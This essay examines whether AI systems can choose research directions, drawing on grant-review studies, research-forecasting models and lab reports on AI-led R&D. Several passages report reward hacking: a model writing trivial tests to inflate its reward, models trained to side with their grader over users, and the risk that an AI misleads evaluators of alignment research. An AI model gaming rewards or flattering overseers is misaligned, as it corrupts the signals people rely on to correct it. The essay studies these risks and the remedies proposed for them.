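Farquhar and colleagues produced a small case of this with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote a program that had to pass them. It earned a reward if the test cases were correct, whether or not they covered the task properly. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers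 had held back. A research agent that helped choose its own benchmark could do the same, and its overseers might not find out for years.

### Rewarding the next step

MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", removes the incentive for hacking over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + expected sum of all later rewards

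MONA replaces the second term, so the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for writing correct tests, then up to 1 more for the share of them its program passes, which is 60% if the tests are varied and 100% if they are trivial. Under ordinary training, varied tests lead to 1.6 points and trivial ones to 2, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the program's reward doesn't count towards the choice of tests, so both kinds earn 1 point, and an overseer who thinks varied tests are more useful can break the tie. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but wrote much better programs.

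Approval is an overseer's estimate of value, and giving it means answering what to try next. The overseer can put as much effort into the answer as it deserves, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets, tournaments and even entire research projects. The only restriction is that approval must not depend on the actual outcome. When they broke this rule in an experiment, hacking over several steps could return.

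The drawback is that the agent learns the overseer's mistakes. It won't learn a move like AlphaGo's, because the overseer would have rated that move poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for future systems whose plans people can't understand. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for existing systems, whose risks they considered limited.

An agent can also earn approval by making a bad step look good. MONA doesn't prevent this, and there is some evidence that training encourages it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader. If a model is convinced that its grader prefers one style of code and starts to write in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers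 therefore trained models on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, and the later versions sided more with the grader. The run included no safety training, so finished products may behave better. But if a model with this habit were asked for a promising research direction, it would suggest whatever its overseer was likely to approve, and if approval were the only signal, no later result would correct it.

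### Rewarding forecasts of hidden results

A third signal comes from past experiments. A forecaster predicts which of two tested ideas worked better, and a program checks the prediction against the recorded results. This rewards accuracy rather than flattery. It also removes the delay, since a model could judge thousands of pairs in a day.

Relying on the record of past research has several weaknesses. A model may recall a result from a paper in its training data rather than predict it. People mostly publish what worked, and no record exists for directions that nobody tried. A model can also learn a superficial pattern, such as that the more complicated of two methods usually wins, which may fail on ideas from outside the collection. Someone who can rank two ideas may also be unable to think of a third that is better than both.

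A laboratory could combine hidden results with approval by training a forecaster on old experiments and using its forecasts as the approval in MONA. This follows the rule against using outcomes, because the forecasts draw on other people's results and never on what the agent's own action led to. The approval would be only as reliable as the forecasts.

### How well people foresee results

Funding bodies have collected far more judgements of this kind than anyone else. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the review scores of more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with what the grants produced. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications, even after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's earlier record. So the reviewers' scores contained information about the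 proposals.

A year later Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the grants with scores in the best 20% because NIH was by then funding few others. Within that group, the scores predicted productivity poorly. The two results are compatible, because reviewers seem able to separate strong proposals from mediocre ones but not to rank the strong ones. When money is short, ranking strong proposals is most of what reviewers have to do.

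Neither analysis could include the proposals that NIH turned down, so an excellent idea that the reviewers rejected would be missing from the data. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because a famous laboratory can attract them for ordinary work.

In a 2018 study of reviewers' agreement rather than their accuracy, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported that 43 reviewers, scoring 25 NIH applications between them, showed essentially no agreement on which were better. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so they were close in quality. Still, an agent that learned from one of these reviewers would learn that reviewer's preferences, which would differ from another's.

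A smaller study followed ideas all the way from proposal to result. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that they received at random, some by human experts and some by a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. An earlier study had found that experts rated such AI ideas as more novel than human ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) sets out how the average scores, on a ten-point scale, changed once people had done the work:

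| What reviewers rated | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas first scored higher on expected effectiveness, at 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, although that difference could be chance. A group that had used the first scores to choose between the two sources of ideas would have gained nothing and perhaps lost a little.

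Reviewers have to speculate about whether a proposal will work until there are experiments to look at. Si and colleagues considered whether the researchers had made the AI ideas worse by altering them along the way, and ruled this out. Selection may be part of the explanation. The AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament among the rest, so the winners were ideas that look good to a judge. If human reviewers miss some of the same flaws as that judge, they will overrate the winners too.

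The stable average score of the human ideas doesn't prove that reviewers can predict how a human idea will turn out. The average can stay the same even if half the ideas do better than expected and half do worse. With 43 projects in total, the study is also too small to show how well the scores ranked individual ideas.

### How well models foresee results

Researchers can test foresight on a larger scale by hiding known results from the predictor. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and recorded which idea in each pair did better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and let it look up related papers. To prevent it from relying on memorized answers, they tested it on 1,585 pairs from papers that appeared after the model's original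 training data ended.

The trained system was right on 77% of these pairs. The best untrained models of the time, including o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up the same papers. Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 human experts to judge pairs about language processing. The system was right on 64.4% of those pairs and the experts on 48.9%.

The experts therefore did no better than chance. This counts against the idea that experienced researchers have a feel for what will work, but the test didn't suit them. They read short descriptions of other people's ideas, whereas a researcher usually chooses within a speciality after weeks of thought and perhaps a pilot experiment. Both ideas in a pair had also been good enough to appear in a paper, and NIH's reviewers did badly in a similar situation.

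On unpublished projects, some of them with AI-generated ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. This is the more relevant figure for new research, and although it is modest, that accuracy can still be useful. Suppose a group uses the system to compare eight ideas in a three-round knockout. If each comparison is right 64% of the time, the best idea wins about 26% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. The system would be less reliable over a long chain of such choices, because small errors add up.

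*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from public leaderboards. With the right training, small models forecast the better idea at least as well as the leading general models. The researchers suggest using such forecasters to reward AI agents for proposing good ideas, but they haven't yet measured how much this helps. A large search could also turn up ideas that score well only because the forecaster is wrong about them.

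Amazon researchers and university colleagues used forecasts to guide a search. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of experiments in nine research settings. The experiments took over 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. A model received lessons from past experiments in a setting and ranked changes that nobody had tried there. The lessons improved the rank correlation between its predictions and the real results by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking.

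The researchers then let the model decide which experiments an agent should run, with a fixed number of choices. Lessons from the same setting raised the best improvement the agent found by 15.8%, and those from other settings by 11.6%. Across 13 models, adding such lessons could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason longer.

That is good evidence that bad choices can come from missing knowledge, and that written lessons can supply some of it. It is also the closest these studies come to the original proposal, in which a worker reads a record of what has happened and says what to try next. But each record took about 66 hours of chip time on average to produce, and the results were numbers that a computer could compare. A laboratory deciding whether to spend three years on a new kind of model has no similar record to learn from.

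Models may also judge ideas by different standards from people. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with reviews by experts. A model acting as overseer might therefore favour sound but unoriginal directions.

### Research that no experiment can score

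All of these studies had results to compare with the predictions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a harder case in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, where experiments provide feedback, from conceptual research, such as working out which dangers matter and whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. He expects people to be able to evaluate the empirical work much as they evaluate other science. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because no experiment or formal proof settles whether it is right.

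If evaluators can't tell good conceptual work from bad, training on their judgements rewards work that looks good to them. A model trying to mislead them could also do so more easily. Carlsmith is still hopeful, because evaluators can examine how the work was produced as well as the work itself. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve evaluation, for example by testing ways of overseeing AI and making the inner workings of models easier to inspect. Conceptual work could follow once evaluators were better at judging it.

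This plan assumes that evaluation methods carry over from questions with known answers to questions without them. In Wen and colleagues' study, accuracy fell from 77% on published ideas to 63.6% on unpublished ones, which is weak evidence that the methods may carry over only partly. Choosing a research direction is also often partly a conceptual question, because two groups can agree on what every experiment will show and still disagree about which result would matter.

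### What laboratories have measured

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported how much of their own research AI now does. OpenAI's figures come from *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Anthropic's come from *When AI builds itself* and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also examined Anthropic from outside in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the figures are about carrying out work that a person had already chosen:

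| Measure | Result | Direction-setting or execution? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents completed unaided (OpenAI) | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | Execution |
| Share of agents' output spent on high-level planning (OpenAI) | Minimal | Direction-setting, but only its volume |
| Share of research and development work that Claude led (Anthropic) | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Mostly execution |
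| Pace of improvement on clearly defined tasks (METR) | 1.9 times the historical rate | Combined effect of both |
| Next steps judged better than the researcher's (Anthropic) | 51% for the best model of November 2025, 64% for that of April 2026 | Choice of the next step |

OpenAI's 46% covers tasks that researchers had decided to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to hand over. OpenAI's interviews with its researchers are more relevant to choosing a research direction. The researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had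 "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

OpenAI wrote in its September post that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Planning makes up a small share of the agents' output, which is consistent with that account, but word counts are a poor guide to influence because a one-sentence instruction to drop a project can redirect a year of work.

Anthropic's index has a similar limitation. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted them into a hierarchy, and had Claude rate how far AI had taken over each kind. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so someone else has usually set the goal. Anthropic found no kind of task that Claude performed with full autonomy.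 The index also weights tasks by the human time they take, so if choosing a direction takes an afternoon and pursuing it takes a year, the choice hardly affects the result.

METR's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no comparison group, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Better choices and faster work would both raise the estimate, so it can't distinguish between them.

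Only the last row of the table comes from a direct test of a strategy question. Anthropic reviewed sessions in which researchers and Claude had worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

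The rise from 51% to 64% is encouraging, though with 129 moments each figure has a margin of error of about eight points. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude chooses better than researchers do. The judge was also given the outcome of the researcher's step but had to predict the outcome of the model's suggestion, because nobody had tried it.

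### Why direction-setting may not hold research back

Anthropic gives several reasons for optimism in *When AI builds itself*, including that AI research rarely depends on a brilliant choice. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which AI systems are already good at.

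Another reason is that people can keep choosing directions while AI does everything else. Anthropic puts setting direction at a single-digit percentage of the work. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI makes the other 95% ten times faster, a project takes 14.5% as long as before, so the group moves about seven times faster. Choosing directions then takes up about a third of the remaining time. Even if AI made the rest instant, the group couldn't move more than 20 times faster unless people also chose faster. The calculation leaves out computing power, which OpenAI describes as another limit on progress. When there aren't enough chips to test every good idea, a bad choice still wastes computing power.

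Quick attempts make choosing less important in another way, which Anthropic's argument implies but doesn't state. A group that can test an idea in a day may try all five approaches. It can also learn which ways of choosing work. The comparison of 10% with 15% needs about 1,360 trials in total, and a laboratory with 100 agents could run that many one-day experiments in two weeks. A comparison that would take a funder 73 years would then be routine, provided that a day is long enough to see whether an idea has worked.

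Anthropic also expects AI systems' judgement to improve. It suggests that research taste may be another ability that they lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The trend in next-step choices supports this a little, as does the work on forecasting, where training turned models that could only guess into useful predictors.

The most ambitious example concerned an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments themselves and shared what they found.

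However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could quickly find out whether each idea had helped. The winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents had become very good at raising the score, but it only partly measured what the researchers wanted to know.
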